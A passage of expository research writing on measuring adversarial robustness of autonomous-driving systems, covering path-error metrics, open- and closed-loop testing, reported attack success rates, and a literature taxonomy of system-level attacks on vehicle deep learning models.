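Half a second is ten frames at 20 frames per second, and a tracker with Apollo's settings starts a track after four frames. A planner could wait longer before responding to a new obstacle, but at 30 miles per hour each extra half second leaves 6.7 metres less to stop for a real one. Sudden braking may not hurt anyone by itself, but a driver close behind may have no time to react.

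### Measuring the plan

Full driving tests are expensive, so some researchers measure how an error changes the planned path instead. One approach runs the planner on the labelled objects and again on the detected ones, then scores the difference between the two paths. Missing a parked car behind the vehicle doesn't change the plan, but missing a stop sign ahead changes it substantially. The score applies only to the planner tested, since a more cautious one might have slowed down anyway.

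The usual measures of path error are the *average displacement error* (ADE) and the *final displacement error* (FDE). If pₖ is the true position at step k of K and p̂ₖ the predicted one, then

$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat p_k-p_k\rVert,\qquad \text{FDE}=\lVert\hat p_K-p_K\rVert$$

Neither depends on what lies beside the path. A one-metre error towards an empty lane counts as much as one towards a cyclist.

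In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed both on a moving Audi Q8. Three kinds of path predictor had errors below 0.08 metres on clean data, but PGD raised the final error to as much as 8 metres. The attack bypassed perception and altered the 97 numbers that describe the car, the lane and nearby traffic, each by up to 0.05. That is 5 centimetres for a position and about 3° for an angle. If road curvature is measured per metre, it is also enough to turn a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. The 8-metre error therefore shows that the predictors are fragile, but it does not correspond to any particular perception error.

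### Closing the loop

The Audi test was *open-loop*, because the predicted paths did not steer the car. In a *closed-loop* test they do, so each decision changes the next image. *AD²* (2026) points out that under attack, one error can lead to further errors, and that few researchers have studied closed-loop robustness. The loop can also correct errors. If one bad frame pushes the car slightly to the left, the next frame shows it off-centre and the controller can steer back.

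*ReasonBreak* (2026) ran closed-loop attacks on two driving models that produce written reasoning as well as a path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48% against its successor, Alpamayo1.5. Some drives were already unsafe without an attack, and in those the attack tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner. Attack success rates should therefore be reported alongside the failure rate without an attack.

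*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts closed-loop measures into safety, such as the collision rate; functionality, such as the share of the route completed; and etiquette, such as average acceleration. Safety measures are of little use without functionality measures, because a car that never moves has a perfect collision rate.

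Recorded datasets can't support these tests directly, because they contain only images from the path the original car took. The tester needs a simulator or a test track. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes in fewer than 1% of drives, the tester needs about 300 drives without a crash. Testing one model this way on 15 corruptions at five levels each takes 22,500 drives, or 375 hours if each drive lasts one minute.

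Closed-loop results still depend on the simulator and the rest of the car. In the lane-keeping tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulated snow greatly impaired driving in one simulator and barely affected it in the other, though the two networks also differed. In the stop-sign tests, gentler braking alone raised violations from zero to between 20% and 50%, depending on the tracker. Researchers should therefore report the planner, tracker settings and braking limit, as well as the perception model, with any closed-loop result.

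### Which systems researchers have attacked

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2017 to January 2024 for *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. Of the 9,748 search results and the papers linked to them, only 21 met the criteria, one of which was a system-level failure. Eighteen concern cars and three drones.

| Part under attack | Papers |
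|---|---|
| Perception | 13 |
| End-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands | 7 |
| Prediction and planning | 1 |
| Localisation | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

Most of the attacks ran in simulation, typically against Apollo or CARLA's built-in driving agents, though some used a real Tesla. One of the strongest results came from SlowTrack, an attack that slows detection and tracking by filling the camera's output with false boxes. It caused crashes with a 95% success rate. Only one paper reported crashes with pedestrians.

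The papers give about equal coverage to systems with one type of sensor and systems with several. The attacks on systems with several types also succeeded, but nearly all of them needed white-box access to the model, which an outsider would rarely have.

The counts measure where researchers have looked, which weakens the inference by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues that object detection and tracking is the most vulnerable part of the car. Image detectors are the easiest target because so many attacks on them already exist. For the same reason, the two zeros do not show that localisation and control are safe. The taxonomy also excludes papers that attacked a vehicle but reported no system-level failure, so it cannot be used to estimate how often attacks fail. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found little research on why some model errors never affect the car's driving, and the papers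 they excluded would be a reasonable place to start.
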